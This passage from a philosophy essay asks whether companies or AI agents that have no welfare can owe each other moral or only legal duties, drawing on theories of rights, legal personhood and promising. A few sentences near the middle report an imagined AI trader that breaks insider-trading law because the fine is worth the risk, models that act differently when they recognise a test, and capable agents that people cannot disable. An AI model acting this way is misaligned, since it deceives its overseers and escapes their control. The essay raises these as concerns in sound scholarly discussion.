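On Wenar's theory, Birch has a claim, but only within a system of norms, such as contract law. A moral claim would require moral norms about buyers that count companies as buyers. Wenar wants to explain which statements about rights make sense to ordinary speakers, not to show which rights people really have, and he says that his analysis does not commit him to any view about what justifies those rights. Few would doubt that it makes sense to say that Alder owes Birch the parts. But Mullins, who defends the interest theory against examples involving roles, points out that people can attribute rights in a "detached" way, without committing themselves. A sceptic could talk about Birch's rights in this way and still think that nobody can wrong Birch.

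Rowan Cruft has raised a problem for Wenar that matters especially for companies. Violating someone's right seems to disrespect that person, and Cruft thinks such disrespect requires failing to respond to something about the right-holder that matters for more than its usefulness. But a right that comes with a role may exist because the role is useful to society, and then the right has little to do with whoever occupies the role. Human buyers at least have other features that deserve respect. If Birch has no welfare, it is hard to say what Alder fails to respect by violating Birch's right.

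Schaab replies that to respect someone is to acknowledge their authority to make demands, and that a role can give them this authority whatever their psychology or well-being. If that is right, Alder could disrespect Birch by ignoring its legitimate demands. But this applies to Birch only if a company can have such authority.

### Authority between two parties

Schaab's idea of respect comes from Stephen Darwall, an American philosopher. If someone is standing on your foot, one reason for them to move is that you are in pain and pain is bad, which gives anyone a reason to help. Darwall thinks they also have another kind of reason, because you can demand that they get off. Perhaps Birch can make a demand even though it feels no pain.

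But third parties can make demands too, so, as Roth points out, the standing to complain doesn't distinguish the promisee from anyone else. Darwall therefore distinguishes the "representative" authority that everyone has as a member of the moral community from the "individual" authority that only the promisee has. A trade journalist who scolds Alder exercises representative authority. When Birch's purchasing director insists on delivery, Birch exercises individual authority, if it has any.

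Darwall holds that this authority comes from the ability to recognise other people's legitimate demands and act on them. LeBar (2019) explains in *Corporations, Moral Agency, and Reactive Attitudes* that those who have this ability can make demands of others and are subject to demands in return. If Alder can understand and respond to moral demands well enough to have duties, then Birch, a company of the same sort, can presumably do so well enough to have claims, without either company needing a welfare.

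Morrison, Mota and Wilhelm, in *Relationships, Authority, and Reasons*, ask what a company would need to have this ability. People must be able to feel resentment or a similar attitude towards the company, and to start a dialogue by expressing it. The company must also be able to recognise the authority of those who address it. Their example is United Airlines, which in 2017 tried to blame a 69-year-old doctor for an incident in which he was seriously injured while being forcibly removed from a flight. The public was angry about the injuries and angrier about the response. Morrison and colleagues don't say whether companies meet their conditions. The public's anger suggests that people treat companies as if they do, but people also get angry at machines, so the anger doesn't show that companies meet them.

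R. Jay Wallace and Michael Thompson emphasize the connection between the two parties more. Wallace starts from relationships such as friendship, in which each friend has a special claim on the other, and in later work extends the idea to any two people. Thompson writes that the parties have fallen into a "peculiar nexus" that limits what one of them may do, even for the sake of charity. For example, Alder couldn't excuse itself to Birch by saying it had given the parts to a hospital.

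Thompson asks what this nexus consists in. Roth doubts that a relationship between the parties can explain it. The relationship between a promisor and a promisee seems to consist partly in one owing something to the other, so it can't explain the owing. People can also wrong complete strangers. Alder and Birch have a relationship, but we know for certain only that it is a legal one.

LeBar sees a further difficulty, which is that relational theories generally require full members of the moral community to be capable of attitudes such as resentment, guilt and forgiveness towards one another. His example is an apology that Mitsubishi executives made in 2015 to James Murphy, an American prisoner of war whom the company had forced to work in a copper mine. In 2009, Murphy and other former prisoners had walked out when Japan's ambassador apologised in general terms to a long list of people. Mitsubishi's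 executives apologised in private for specific wrongs and then bowed. Murphy accepted, and said he hadn't expected so much feeling.

LeBar thinks this remorse was essential to Mitsubishi's apology, but the executives who felt it had joined the company long after the war. Following French, he tentatively suggests that a company can authorise people to feel on its behalf, so that their remorse counts as the company's.

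In LeBar's example, a company has wronged a human being, but nobody is in Murphy's position when Alder wrongs Birch. If the executives' feelings mattered because Murphy needed to see them, then Alder's apology to Birch is complete without them, because Birch doesn't need consoling. A discount and a new delivery date might be enough to repair the relationship. But if feelings are part of any moral relationship, Alder and Birch can have one only through their staff, and two AI agents that dealt with each other without any staff could not have one. LeBar allows that a machine such as Data, the android in *Star Trek*, might in principle have a substitute for feelings, though he thinks we have no idea yet what it would be like.

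### Could a company matter for its own sake?

So far we have assumed that Birch has no welfare that matters for its own sake. Silver (2018), in *Can a Corporation be Worthy of Moral Consideration?*, challenges this assumption. Nearly everyone who defends corporate agency denies that companies are moral patients, and Silver argues that this combination of views is unstable. He considers five accounts of what gives something moral status, and claims that anyone who believes in corporate agency should think that companies can satisfy all five.

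The least demanding view comes from Paul Taylor, an environmental philosopher, who holds that anything with a good of its own, including plants and microbes, deserves some respect. Silver says that companies have such a good, since making a profit is good for a company and losing its market is bad for it. He adds that a policy could benefit a company in the long run, after every present shareholder, employee and customer had left. But new shareholders, employees and customers would presumably get the benefit. The example shows that a company's good can differ from the good of its current members, but it doesn't show that the company's good matters apart from anyone's good.

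On a Kantian account, moral status comes from practical reasoning, and Silver argues that if companies are agents of the kind French and Pettit describe, they reason about what to do. On a third account, from Agnieszka Jaworska, moral status requires the capacity to care, which she thinks involves emotions such as joy and grief. Silver replies that judgments about what is valuable might organise a company's behaviour the way emotions organise ours.

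Silver's argument is harder to accept for pleasure and pain. A company that loses money may lay off staff or rush into bad projects, and one that wins an award as a good place to work may buy everyone champagne. Silver thinks these reactions make an initial case that companies have states that work like pain and pleasure. But they could equally be reactions to missing or meeting a goal, and a chess program also changes its plans when it loses a piece. Silver adds that if consciousness is what counts, we can't be sure companies lack it, because they are so unlike us that we might not notice it, and the stakes are too high to assume they aren't conscious. But uncertainty isn't evidence that they are, and if it were enough by itself to justify caution, we would have to be just as cautious about football clubs and any other group that can act.

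Silver's conclusion is conditional, so someone could also respond by denying that companies are agents. He expects companies' rights to be modest, since they don't fear death and may be content to be broken up at the right price.

His five accounts have different consequences for duties to agents without interests. If Birch can suffer, Alder can wrong it, but only because Birch then has interests. The Kantian account is more relevant, because it would make Birch worthy of respect as a reasoner even if nothing was good or bad for it. Hess would reject this, since she ties our rights and protections to vulnerability. Her view explains well why we protect people from hunger and humiliation, but it is less clear whether it explains why a debtor owes money to a rich creditor who will never miss it.

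In *Do Corporations Deserve Moral Consideration?* (2025), Vaidya agrees with Silver that companies have moral standing but denies that they have it because they are sentient. Vaidya bases moral standing on computational intelligence tied to preferences. Many AI systems would then have moral standing too, and perhaps even a chess program, if its tendency to seek checkmate counts as a preference. In that case, its opponent would have at least a slight moral reason to let it win. Most people would take this as a sign that such minimal preferences aren't enough for moral standing.

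### The verdicts

Theories that base a duty on the recipient's welfare allow a duty to Birch only if they make an exception or if Birch has a welfare. Theories based on control, roles or authority don't require Birch to have a welfare, but they do require it to have a moral power or standing that its legal position doesn't guarantee. The table shows what each theory implies about a moral duty to Birch, assuming Alder can have moral duties.

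| Theory | Can Alder owe Birch the parts? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Interest theory (Raz) | Yes as he states it, no without his exception | Companies count as "artificial persons", although their well-being has no ultimate value |
| Generic interest theory (Jonker) | Probably not, though Jonker leaves it open | Buyers have reason to care about delivery, but Birch may be unable to care about anything |
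| Will theory (Hart) | Yes, if Birch's power of release is moral as well as legal | Control over the duty is enough, and welfare is irrelevant |
| Kantian will theory (Wright) | Perhaps, by transfer from people | Companies lack innate freedom, but people can transfer rights of property and contract |
| Role-based theory (Wenar) | Yes, within any system of norms that counts Birch as a buyer | Buyers as such want delivery, whatever their psychology |
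| Relational theories (Darwall, Wallace, Thompson) | Yes, if companies can have moral authority without feelings or can borrow the feelings of their staff | The duty depends on standing between the parties, not on welfare |

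## Are the duties between such agents only legal ones?

On the legal-only account, Alder's duty to Birch comes from contract law and is not based on any moral duty between the two companies. So nobody needs to show that Birch has a welfare or any moral authority.

### The case for stopping at the law

Contract law covers nearly everything anyone might want to do about the parts, from insisting on delivery to cancelling the order or suing for compensation. We can describe and largely predict all this without deciding whether anything is good or bad for Birch. A moral duty between the companies would explain nothing further, so the simplest view is that there isn't one.

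Kurki (2019) argues in *The Legal Personhood of Artificial Intelligences* that an AI system could make legal contracts without any felt understanding of what a contract is. Its business partners need only be able to rely on it to adjust its later behaviour to what it signed. He adds that mental states may be necessary for moral contracts, "but certainly not for legal contracts". This suits the legal-only account, since companies and some programs could meet that condition for legal contracts. But Kurki says only that moral contracts might need mental states, so this doesn't show that Alder and Birch have no moral contract.

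The Seven Pillars Institute's *Corporations, Moral Status of* attributes to the economist Milton Friedman the harsher view that a company has only legal obligations. On that view, a company has no duty to avoid lying or stealing unless the law forbids it. The legal-only account is narrower and more plausible. It covers only what agents without interests owe one another, so someone who accepts it can still condemn a company for cheating pensioners.

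### Legal personhood as a bundle

On the usual definition, a legal person is anything that has, or can have, legal rights or duties. Kurki thinks this is too simple. Animal-welfare laws arguably give animals rights against cruelty, and slaves in the American South could appeal against criminal convictions, yet lawyers don't normally class either as legal persons. He proposes that legal personhood is a bundle of elements, as many lawyers think ownership is, and that an entity can have some of them without the others. Kurki imagines a woman, Solveig, who can own property and sign contracts but whom anyone may hit or kill without legal consequences. She has part of the bundle, but it would be strange to call her a legal person without qualification.

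Kurki divides the elements into passive ones, which a newborn baby can have, and active ones, which require some ability to act and to understand rules. A baby can own a house, and a lawyer can sue in the baby's name, but the baby can't sign a contract or be held liable for breaking one. The sale of the parts involves both kinds.

| Element | Kind | Its role in the sale |
|---|---|---|
| Owning property | Passive | Birch can become the owner of the parts |
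| Being a party to a contract | Passive | Birch can hold a claim against Alder |
| Standing in court | Passive | A lawyer can sue in Birch's name |
| Legal competence | Active | Birch can accept Alder's offer or release Alder |
| Legal responsibility | Active | Alder must pay if it breaks the contract |
| Protection of life and body | Passive | None |

The law therefore only had to supply the first few elements to give Birch a claim to the parts, whether or not Birch is a person in some deep sense. A legislature could supply the same elements to a program able to use them.

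Kurki also distinguishes a legal person from a legal platform, which is a set of rights and duties under one name. If Mary founds a company as its only member, she has two platforms, "Mary" and "Mary Inc.", and the law normally keeps their debts apart. On Kurki's view, though, Mary is the only legal person. Suppose she owned all of both Alder and Birch. A contract between them would move her money from one platform to another, and if Alder broke it, it is hard to see whom it would wrong, except perhaps Birch's creditors. The legal-only account handles this case well, because it allows a legal duty between the two companies even if breaching it would wrong no one.

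### Can the law give claims to anything?

Supporters of the account sometimes put no limit on what the law can make a legal person. David Gunkel and Jordan Wales, whom Kurki quotes, write that a decision by some legal authority is all it takes for an AI system to be one. Kurki replies with the example of a sip of coffee he took at 5.35pm on 26 June 2022. A parliament could declare the sip a legal person, but it is hard to understand what the declaration would mean, because nothing is good or bad for a sip of coffee and it can't do anything.

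In 2017 New Zealand made the Whanganui River a legal person without claiming that it is conscious, as *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) points out. Some legal systems also treat religious idols as persons. Kurki accepts that such laws are valid and may have good effects, but he denies that a river or an idol can hold a claim, even if a statute says it can. Claims belong to parties that others can wrong, and he thinks a river lacks the ultimate value, in Raz's sense, that this requires. An idol's legal position, on his account, really belongs to whoever administers it. Kurki allows that someone who shares the Māori view of the river as a living and spiritual whole has reason to disagree, but that disagreement is about what the river is, which a parliament can't settle by voting.

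Birch seems to fail the same test, since Raz thought that the well-being of companies had only instrumental value. Kurki makes an exception for companies because they are shared human projects. Suppose Mary buys a service from a group of friends. She owes the money to the group rather than to any one friend, because the group may decide to invest it, share it out or give it to charity. The members care about the project and have a say in it, so the group's claim rests on human interests even though the members don't each have a separate claim. This is convincing for a small partnership, but it is less clear that a company owned mostly by pension funds is anyone's shared project.

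Kurki extends the idea to AI. An AI system that runs a foundation for preserving an old manuscript could hold claims as the foundation's administrator, because people thought the manuscript worth preserving. He also imagines a property tycoon who sets up a company, AI Inc., to promote business in a district where he owns land, and then hands the company over entirely to an AI system. If Elisabeth contracts to pay AI Inc. $5,000, she owes the money to the company and not to the tycoon, who benefits only as much as any other landowner there.

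If a programming error turned such a system to a purpose that harmed everyone, including its creator, the system would no longer serve any human project. Kurki still thinks it would hold claims as long as the law recognised its contracts, because contract law would make little sense if some of its duties were owed to nobody. He adds that the legal system would probably be making a moral mistake.

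This answer weakens the limit he began with. The runaway system has no ultimate value and no human project behind it, and it gets its claims because it fills a role in contract law that nothing else can fill. A defender of the legal-only account can therefore drop the river example and still rely on Birch. The account needs only the law's ability to give contractual claims to anything that can make and carry out contracts.

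### Duties without rights

An AI system can't break the law at present, because no law applies to it. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) reports that no AI system is yet a legal person, and *Operational Agency* (2026) describes AI as property under current law, with no rights or duties. *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?* (O'Keefe, 2025) compares telling AI systems to follow the law to telling cows to follow it.

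O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Law-Following AI*, propose to change this by giving AI agents legal duties without rights. An AI agent would become a "legal actor", meaning the law would treat its actions as its own and impose duties on it. The law already protects babies and people in comas without imposing duties on them, so O'Keefe and colleagues see no contradiction in imposing duties without granting rights. They think that if a knife could perceive that someone was about to use it for murder, and could retract its blade, it would be reasonable to require it to do so. They acknowledge that the historical precedent for duties without rights is slavery, and they reject it as a model. The comparison is much less troubling if the agent has no interests, but people dispute whether AI agents have any.

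O'Keefe objects to the seemingly simpler rule that an AI agent breaks the law whenever a human being who did the same thing would break it. He argues that AI agents may soon do things that no human being can do, such as delegating work to copies of themselves or erasing their own memories, and a jury would struggle to imagine a person doing them. The rule also couldn't cover laws written only for AI agents, which would have no human version.

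O'Keefe and colleagues write of AI agents' duties "to persons", and they are mainly concerned with criminal and constitutional law. Suppose instead that one AI agent buys data from another, and that neither has any rights. Hohfeld pairs every duty to a party with a claim held by that party, so the seller can't owe the data to a buyer that has no claims. The seller could owe the data to the buyer's principal, which is roughly how statutes on electronic agents treat such sales, or it could have a duty, owed to nobody, to supply the data. So the proposal shows how an agent without interests might have legal duties, but two such agents can owe each other duties only if the law gives them at least some claims.

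Existing examples support this. Hernandez Delgado (2025), in *The Law-Following AI Framework*, finds several kinds of entity that have legal duties without being legal persons, including Spanish investment funds and British authorised unit trusts. Each has its own tax identity and pool of assets, and can be taken to court. But an entity with assets has some rights, and so has part of Kurki's bundle. It needs that part because a court can't make an agent pay compensation if the agent can't own anything.

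### When nobody will enforce the duty

Suppose another buyer offers Alder a better price for the parts, and Alder knows that Birch would have to spend $30,000 on lawyers to recover its $20,000. Why should Alder deliver the parts to Birch?

The legal-only account has an awkward consequence under one well-known theory of law. The American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes, whom O'Keefe and colleagues quote, wrote that a legal duty is "nothing but a prediction" that a court will make the person who breaks it suffer. Kolt (2026), in *Superintelligence and Law*, finds a similar idea in the English jurist John Austin, who saw laws as a sovereign's commands backed by threats. If Holmes was right and Birch won't sue, Alder has hardly any legal duty left, and on the legal-only account it has no other duty to Birch.

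Hart offers a better answer. He thought that people in a working legal system use its rules as standards for judging their own conduct and each other's, and he called this attitude the internal point of view. A person can take it without believing that the rules are morally right, so Hart's answer doesn't rely on morality. On this view Alder still has a duty to deliver, because failing to deliver breaches the standards of contract law whether or not anyone sues.

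One of Kurki's examples supports Hart here. The Smiths book a suite in a small hotel. A family of twelve then asks for the whole building, so the owner moves the Smiths to a room across the road that is just as good for them, at a 30 per cent discount. Everyone gains, and a court would have little or nothing to compensate. But the owner has broken the contract, because the Smiths didn't agree to the change. Holmes would find it hard to say what duty the owner broke.

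An agent can apparently take the internal point of view, or something that works like it, without feeling anything. In the United States, directors who deliberately make their company break the law violate their own duty of good faith, so company law encourages companies to obey the law even when breaking it would be profitable. O'Keefe and colleagues want designers to make AI agents similarly disposed to obey. The alternative is an agent like Kurki's imaginary AI trader, which estimates its chance of getting caught and the size of the fine, concludes that insider trading is profitable on average, and goes ahead.

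Threats may also work badly on very capable systems. Kolt notes that people may be unable to disable an agent that outperforms them, and that the usual penalties may not deter it because its motives may be too different from those of people and companies. But it is hard to build an agent that is disposed to obey the law. Hernandez Delgado warns that an AI agent may only learn to look lawful, since experiments have found models that behave differently when they recognise a test.

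A perfect disposition explains why Alder would deliver, but not why it should, which is what Alder's board wanted to know. Hart's theory lets us answer that the rules require it. That is true, but it won't satisfy a board that asks why the rules matter when breaking them is safe. The question is realistic, since executives regularly see opportunities for illegal profit where prosecution is unlikely or the penalty is smaller than the gain, according to an article in HuffPost. The defender can say that Alder has moral reasons to obey whenever people would otherwise get hurt, and only the legal reason when no people are affected. That position is coherent, but it means that Birch's own loss never gives Alder a moral reason to deliver.

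### No law, or two laws

Suppose Alder promises to sell the parts to Birch in a place with no working courts and no law of contract, then sells them to someone else. If the duties between such agents are only legal, Alder owed Birch nothing, however solemn the agreement.

The defender can accept this and add that such gaps are rarer than they seem, because a legal rule can apply even if no judge will ever hear the case. O'Keefe and colleagues mention rules that bind the executive branch of the US government but will probably never come before a court. Hart's theory can explain how those rules impose duties, which Holmes's can't easily do.

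This reply is less satisfactory if companies trade successfully for years without a state's backing. They may follow customs about delivery and payment, and criticise any company that doesn't. These customs look much like Hart's rules. If the defender calls them law, "law" comes to include whatever rules traders accept among themselves, and the legal-only account starts to resemble the agreement-based one. If the defender denies that they are law, then on the legal-only account the traders are mistaken when they say that one company owes another a delivery. States would be making the same mistake about any understanding that treaty law doesn't cover.

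Laws can also conflict. Alder's country might ban exports of the parts while a court in Birch's country orders Alder to deliver them. Hernandez Delgado raises such conflicts as a difficulty for AI agents whose designers want them to follow "the law", since there may be no single law to follow. O'Keefe and colleagues consider having an AI agent predict how a court would rule, much as US federal judges sometimes predict how a state's highest court would decide a question of state law. But this would not resolve Alder's conflict, because Alder could predict both courts' rulings and still not know which to obey.

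The defender can reply that no fact about Alder and Birch settles the matter, and that Alder's managers should decide by considering the people involved. This seems right. Before deciding whether to defy an export ban, most of us would want to know what the parts are for and whom they might harm, and we wouldn't give much weight to the effect on Birch itself.

### Criticising a bad law of contract

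Suppose a legislature allows any company more than fifty years old to cancel its contracts with younger companies without compensation. Alder, an old company, has a contract with Birch, a new one. The law looks unfair to Birch. But if Birch's claims exist only in law, and the new law has removed them, Alder does Birch no wrong by cancelling.

The defender can still criticise the law on behalf of people, because Birch's shareholders lose money, new firms struggle to find suppliers, and customers pay more. Kurki distinguishes reasons for making something a legal person for its own sake from instrumental reasons, such as the economic benefits of treating companies as separate persons. If Birch's legal status rests entirely on instrumental reasons, it makes sense to judge the rules about its contracts in the same way. The view would still differ from the effects-based account, because people's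 interests would explain why we should have a law of contract, while the law itself would determine who owes what to whom.

The defender can also explain why some legal decisions about personhood are terrible and others are merely inconvenient. In *Dred Scott* (1857), the US Supreme Court held that Black Americans could not be citizens. Slavery wronged them whatever the court said, so there was a truth about them that the law ought to have recognised. On the legal-only account, there is no comparable truth about Birch.

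The legal philosopher John Finnis, whom Kurki discusses, draws a stronger conclusion from *Dred Scott*. He holds that law exists for the sake of persons, and that judges should start from a realistic and just account of who is a person and interpret the law to fit it as far as possible. Finnis belongs to the natural law tradition, whose supporters typically hold that we can't separate what the law is from what it morally ought to be. If they are right, no duty is purely legal, and the legal-only account fails for human beings and companies alike. The account therefore depends on legal positivism, the view that a law can exist whatever its moral merits. This isn't a serious weakness, since Kurki describes natural law as the minority approach.

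A harder case is an unfair law that leaves no human worse off. Suppose two ownerless companies are run entirely by software, and a statute lets one of them empty the other's bank account for no reason. Someone who thinks the duties between such agents are only legal can't object to the statute. Many people will feel that something is wrong, but that feeling may come from picturing a cheated owner, and neither company has one.

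### Is there a moral duty to obey the law?

If every moral agent has a moral duty to obey the law, and Alder is a moral agent, then Alder has a moral duty as well as a legal one to deliver the parts. The same would be true of every other legal duty a moral agent has.

Legal scholars dispute whether there is a moral duty to obey the law, and they had already been expressing doubts for two decades when Greenawalt (1985) wrote *The Natural Duty to Obey the Law*. In a passage that O'Keefe and colleagues quote, he observed that officials adopt some rules they never expect anyone to enforce in full. It is hard to believe that every small breach of such a rule is morally wrong. The case for obeying contract law is stronger, because companies choose to make contracts and profit from other companies' reliability.

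One argument for obedience appeals to fairness. Knowledge at Wharton discusses a tax that only about half of those who owe it pay honestly. The cheats already treat the honest taxpayers unfairly, and anyone who joins them makes this worse. Similarly, Alder gains when other firms keep contracts that have become inconvenient, so it would take advantage of them if it broke its own whenever it could get away with it. *Breaking the Law Under Competitive Pressure* relies instead on a limited version of Kant's test, which asks whether we could consistently endorse other people acting as we do. Alder could hardly endorse a general practice of breaking contracts when nobody will sue, because it wants its own suppliers to deliver.

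*Is There a Duty to Obey the Law?* argues that a natural duty to promote social peace can support a duty to obey the common law, which judges develop case by case, but not a duty to obey the state. Much of the contract law of English-speaking countries is common law, so the argument might well cover the sale of the parts. But the duty to promote peace belongs to individuals, so it may bind Alder's managers and not Alder itself.

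The defender has a good reply to all these arguments, which is that a duty to obey the law isn't a duty to Birch. Alder might owe it to its fellow citizens or to nobody in particular, like the duty not to cut down a redwood for fun. In practice, this duty would look very similar to a duty to Birch. If Birch cancelled the order, for example, Alder would have no legal duty left to obey, so its moral duty would disappear too. The two duties differ in whom Alder wrongs by keeping the parts.

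The argument from fairness is the hardest of these for the defender to answer. If Alder takes unfair advantage of those who keep their contracts, it presumably wrongs them, and Birch may be one of them. The defender has to say that the real victims are the people who paid for Birch's reliability, such as shareholders who went without a dividend so that Birch could pay its suppliers on time. That is plausible, but it explains the wrong by its effects on people rather than by the law alone.

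A duty to obey the law also can't be the source of a duty to keep an agreement that the law doesn't recognise. Suppose Alder's and Birch's directors agree to the sale orally, in a country that enforces such sales only if they are in writing. Alder can then keep the parts without breaking any law. Anyone who thinks Alder still owes them to Birch must base that duty on the agreement.

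## Can an agreement between such agents create a moral duty?

If Alder owes Birch the parts under an oral agreement that no court will enforce, the duty must come from what the two companies said to each other. The Scottish philosopher David Hume found it hard to see how words could create a duty even between human beings. He called promising "one of the most mysterious and incomprehensible operations" imaginable, and compared it to the Catholic doctrine that a priest's words turn bread into the body of Christ.

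The duty to keep a promise is puzzling partly because it doesn't seem to depend on what was promised. Klass (2020) points out in *Promise, Agreement, Contract* that a promise can make a morally neutral act required, whether or not the act is worth doing for its own sake. Philosophers have explained this in several ways, and most of their explanations include a step about what people want, need or stand to lose. We can test whether an explanation works for Alder and Birch by asking whose interest that step could refer to if neither company has any.

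### When the promise has to matter to the promisee

T. M. Scanlon thinks that breaking a promise is wrong for much the same reason that deceiving someone is wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Promises* (2008) gives his principle. Suppose A deliberately leads B to expect that A will do something, knowing that B wants to be assured of it. A intends to assure B and has good reason to think he has succeeded. Both know all this, and each knows that the other knows it. Then A must do it, unless B agrees otherwise or A has some special justification.

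Two companies can come close to meeting these conditions. Birch's purchasing director asks for a firm date, Alder's sales director gives one, and both companies record the call. Birch even wants assurance in a sense, since it won't schedule its machines without it. But Scanlon justifies the principle by arguing that people's reasons for not wanting to be deceived outweigh others' reasons for deceiving them. A human promisee can have such reasons even if she loses nothing by the breach, because she wanted to be able to count on the promise. Birch only gets a wrong date in its production schedule, and if nothing is good or bad for Birch, that gives it no complaint of its own.

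Applying Scanlon's principle to the people behind Birch instead of to Birch itself doesn't help much. A shareholder would gain from the delivery, but she has probably never heard of the order, so Alder hasn't led her to expect anything. The purchasing director does meet the principle's conditions, since she wanted assurance and got it. But if Alder owed the parts to her, she could release Alder from the duty even after leaving for a job at Cedar, and Birch couldn't. So the principle may show that Alder treated the director badly, but it fails to explain what Alder owes Birch.

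The principle faces a problem even between people when nobody believes the promisor. If someone has broken so many promises that his friends no longer expect him to keep them, a new promise gives them no assurance, so he seems to escape the duty. A company that was unreliable enough would escape it in the same way.

Judith Jarvis Thomson thought that a promise is an invitation to rely on the promisor, and that breaking it wrongs the promisee only if the promisee suffers some loss. Birch can rely on Alder, for example by turning down another supplier, and the cost will show up in its accounts. But if only losses to people matter, Birch hasn't suffered the kind of loss Thomson had in mind.

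The philosopher David Owens gives a different reason to care about promises. In *Promises and Conflicting Obligations* (2016), he treats promising as a normative power, which we use by communicating that we intend to take on an obligation by that very act. He thinks we have this power because of an "authority interest". If a friend promises you a lift home, you gain the right to require it. Owens says that human beings often want such authority for its own sake, not only to predict or coordinate what others do.

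Birch wants control over Alder's deliveries too, but apparently only so that it can plan production. That leaves Birch with exactly the motives that Owens says aren't the whole story. Someone could build a trading program that sought authority over other agents for no further purpose, but this would give the program a goal and not an interest. It would be odd if a designer could multiply moral claims by choosing what the software collects. Nor can Birch's shareholders lend it their own interest in authority, because the agreement doesn't let them ring Alder and demand anything. Owens's explanation therefore fails for Birch, and Raz doubts that even people have the interest it relies on, as Molina (2019) notes in *Is There Value in Keeping a Promise?*

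### Promises that serve the people behind the companies

Raz also thinks that promising is a normative power, but his explanation leaves more room for companies. He holds that people "(or institutions)" have such a power when it is desirable that they have it. In his early work, he argued that the power to promise is desirable because people have an interest in forming special bonds with one another. Alder and Birch might have a bond after ten years of repeat orders, but nobody would expect either to value it as people value friendship. Raz later emphasised the control that promising gives people over their lives, and added that the value of the power needs "a somewhat different explanation" when institutions hold it.

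One explanation is that it's good for people when companies can bind themselves. If Alder can commit itself months ahead, Birch can hire workers before the parts arrive, and customers can order machines that don't exist yet.

It's less clear why this gives Alder a reason to keep a particular promise. On Raz's view, a promise to water a neighbour's plants gives you a reason to water them and also a reason to disregard some competing considerations, such as your own plants needing more care. Alder would likewise have a reason to deliver and a reason to ignore a slightly better offer from Cedar. Molina objects that being able to take on special obligations may be valuable even if performing some of them is not. Suppose Birch's board has decided to close the factory, and nobody has remembered to cancel the order. People in general still benefit from companies' ability to make commitments, but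 nobody benefits from this delivery. An efficiency theorist of contract, who thinks the point of such agreements is to create wealth, might see no reason for Alder to deliver.

Raz later answered that every promise gives the promisee "normative assurance", which Molina takes to mean an opportunity to develop an interest in what was promised. A neighbour who doesn't care about her plants today may care next week, and until then the promisor has to keep the option open for her. Faggion (2025), in *Promises as protected reasons*, thinks this idea supplies the foundation Raz's theory had lacked. Molina finds it unclear even for human promisees. The idea is even harder to apply to Birch, because an entity that can't have interests can't develop one. Birch can make new plans that depend on the parts, and people can acquire interests in those plans. So Raz's theory can cover the sale only by relying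 on the interests of the people involved.

Hume and John Rawls also rely on interests that people share, but they think promising depends on a social practice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy separates two claims about this. One is that promises couldn't exist without a convention, just as nobody could hit a home run without the rules of baseball. This is no problem for agents without interests, since two chess programs can castle and two companies can make each other a firm offer. The other is that the convention explains why we have a duty to keep promises, and that explanation depends on interests.

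Rawls bases the duty on a principle of fairness, which requires people to do their part in a just institution if they have voluntarily accepted its benefits. Like the argument from fairness for obeying contract law, this one depends on people. If nothing is good for Alder, only its owners and staff have benefited from other firms' reliability. Alder might have to keep its word out of fairness to the people who made those firms reliable, such as workers who gave up a weekend to deliver Alder's steel on time.

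Hume explains promise-keeping in two stages. People first keep their promises because they see that everyone gains from the practice. They then develop a moral sentiment in favour of keeping promises, with help from education and "the artifices of politicians". A company can reach the first stage by noticing that a good reputation is profitable. The moral sentiment belongs to human beings, who approve of reliable companies because reliability is good for the public.

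Liberman (2020) gives standard objections to explaining the duty to keep a promise by self-interest or by a shared practice. A traveller who cons the people of a remote town out of their cash, promises to repay them and disappears may never suffer for it, so self-interest can't explain why he should keep his word. Scanlon imagines strangers from different societies on opposite banks of a river, whose hunting weapons have landed on each other's side. They promise to exchange the weapons, although they share no practice of promising. Two shipping companies with no customs in common might agree to return each other's stray containers in the same way. If one of them kept both containers, many people would feel that it had wronged the other, but it is hard to know how much of this feeling would remain if they were sure that no person had lost anything.

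Scanlon also objects that the practice theory is wrong about who the victim is. If Stephanie's friend breaks his promise to help her move, he has wronged Stephanie, and any damage to the practice of promising is a minor matter. This objection is strong when the promisee is a person but much weaker when it is Birch, because people who rely on the practice have something to lose and Birch, by assumption, doesn't. Niko Kolodny and R. Jay Wallace try to meet the objection by combining the two theories. The practice explains the duty, and the promisee's disappointed trust explains why the breach wrongs the promisee in particular. For Alder and Birch, the part about trust fails for the same reason that Scanlon's principle does. That leaves a duty to support a useful practice, which Alder doesn't owe to Birch.

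If no one has a natural power to promise, agreements may have to rely on a practice alone. Murphy (2025) argues against natural normative powers in *If You Do Have the Power to Promise, We'll Grant you All the Rest*, and recalls how heavily early modern philosophers relied on promising. Grotius and Locke used implicit promises to explain why civil law binds anyone, but this left open where the duty to keep promises comes from.

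Charles Fried, an American scholar of contract law, bases the duty on respect for people's autonomy and on trust, rather than on usefulness. A person who makes a promise deliberately invites someone else to trust her, and breaking it abuses that trust, much as lying does. Holding her to the promise also treats her as someone able to decide for herself what to take on. But Birch's trust in Alder may amount to a good score in a credit database, and it isn't obvious what Alder abuses by breaking its promise. If companies deserve respect simply because they can reason, as on the Kantian view that Silver discusses, Fried's theory might apply to Birch directly. Otherwise the autonomy at stake is that of the people who do business through the company. This is convincing for a carpenter who trades as a one-woman firm, but less so for a retired teacher whose pension fund owns a few shares in Birch,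 because she had no part in choosing the deal.

### Gilbert's theory of joint commitment

Margaret Gilbert's theory of agreements doesn't appeal to anyone's interests, so it is the best hope for the agreement-based account. Most theorists of rights start with an ordinary duty and add something, such as an interest the duty serves, to explain why it is owed to the right-holder. In *Rights and Demands*, Gilbert calls this the "duty-plus" assumption and argues that it may well be a mistake.

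She also rejects the usual view that agreements are exchanges of promises. In *Agreements, Coercion, and Obligation*, Gilbert (1993) imagines that Mike agrees to walk the dog at three and Jane agrees to feed it at five. If they had simply exchanged promises, Mike's duty would begin before Jane's, because he spoke first. And if Mike then failed to walk the dog, Jane's promise would still bind her to feed it, although the agreement no longer would. Similarly, if Alder and Birch had each made an unconditional promise, Birch would still owe $50,000 for parts that Alder had decided to keep. Making the promises conditional doesn't solve the problem, because if each side promises to do its part only if the other does, neither yet has a reason to start.

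Gilbert proposes that an agreement is a joint decision, which consists in a joint commitment to a plan. Two parties make a joint commitment when each openly expresses its readiness to be committed together with the other, and it is common knowledge between them that both have done so. "Common knowledge", a term from the philosopher David Lewis, means roughly that the fact is out in the open. So when Alder's sales director proposes 1,000 parts for $50,000 and Birch's purchasing director says yes, the commitment is complete. It doesn't require an existing practice of promising, or that either side expect the other to perform.

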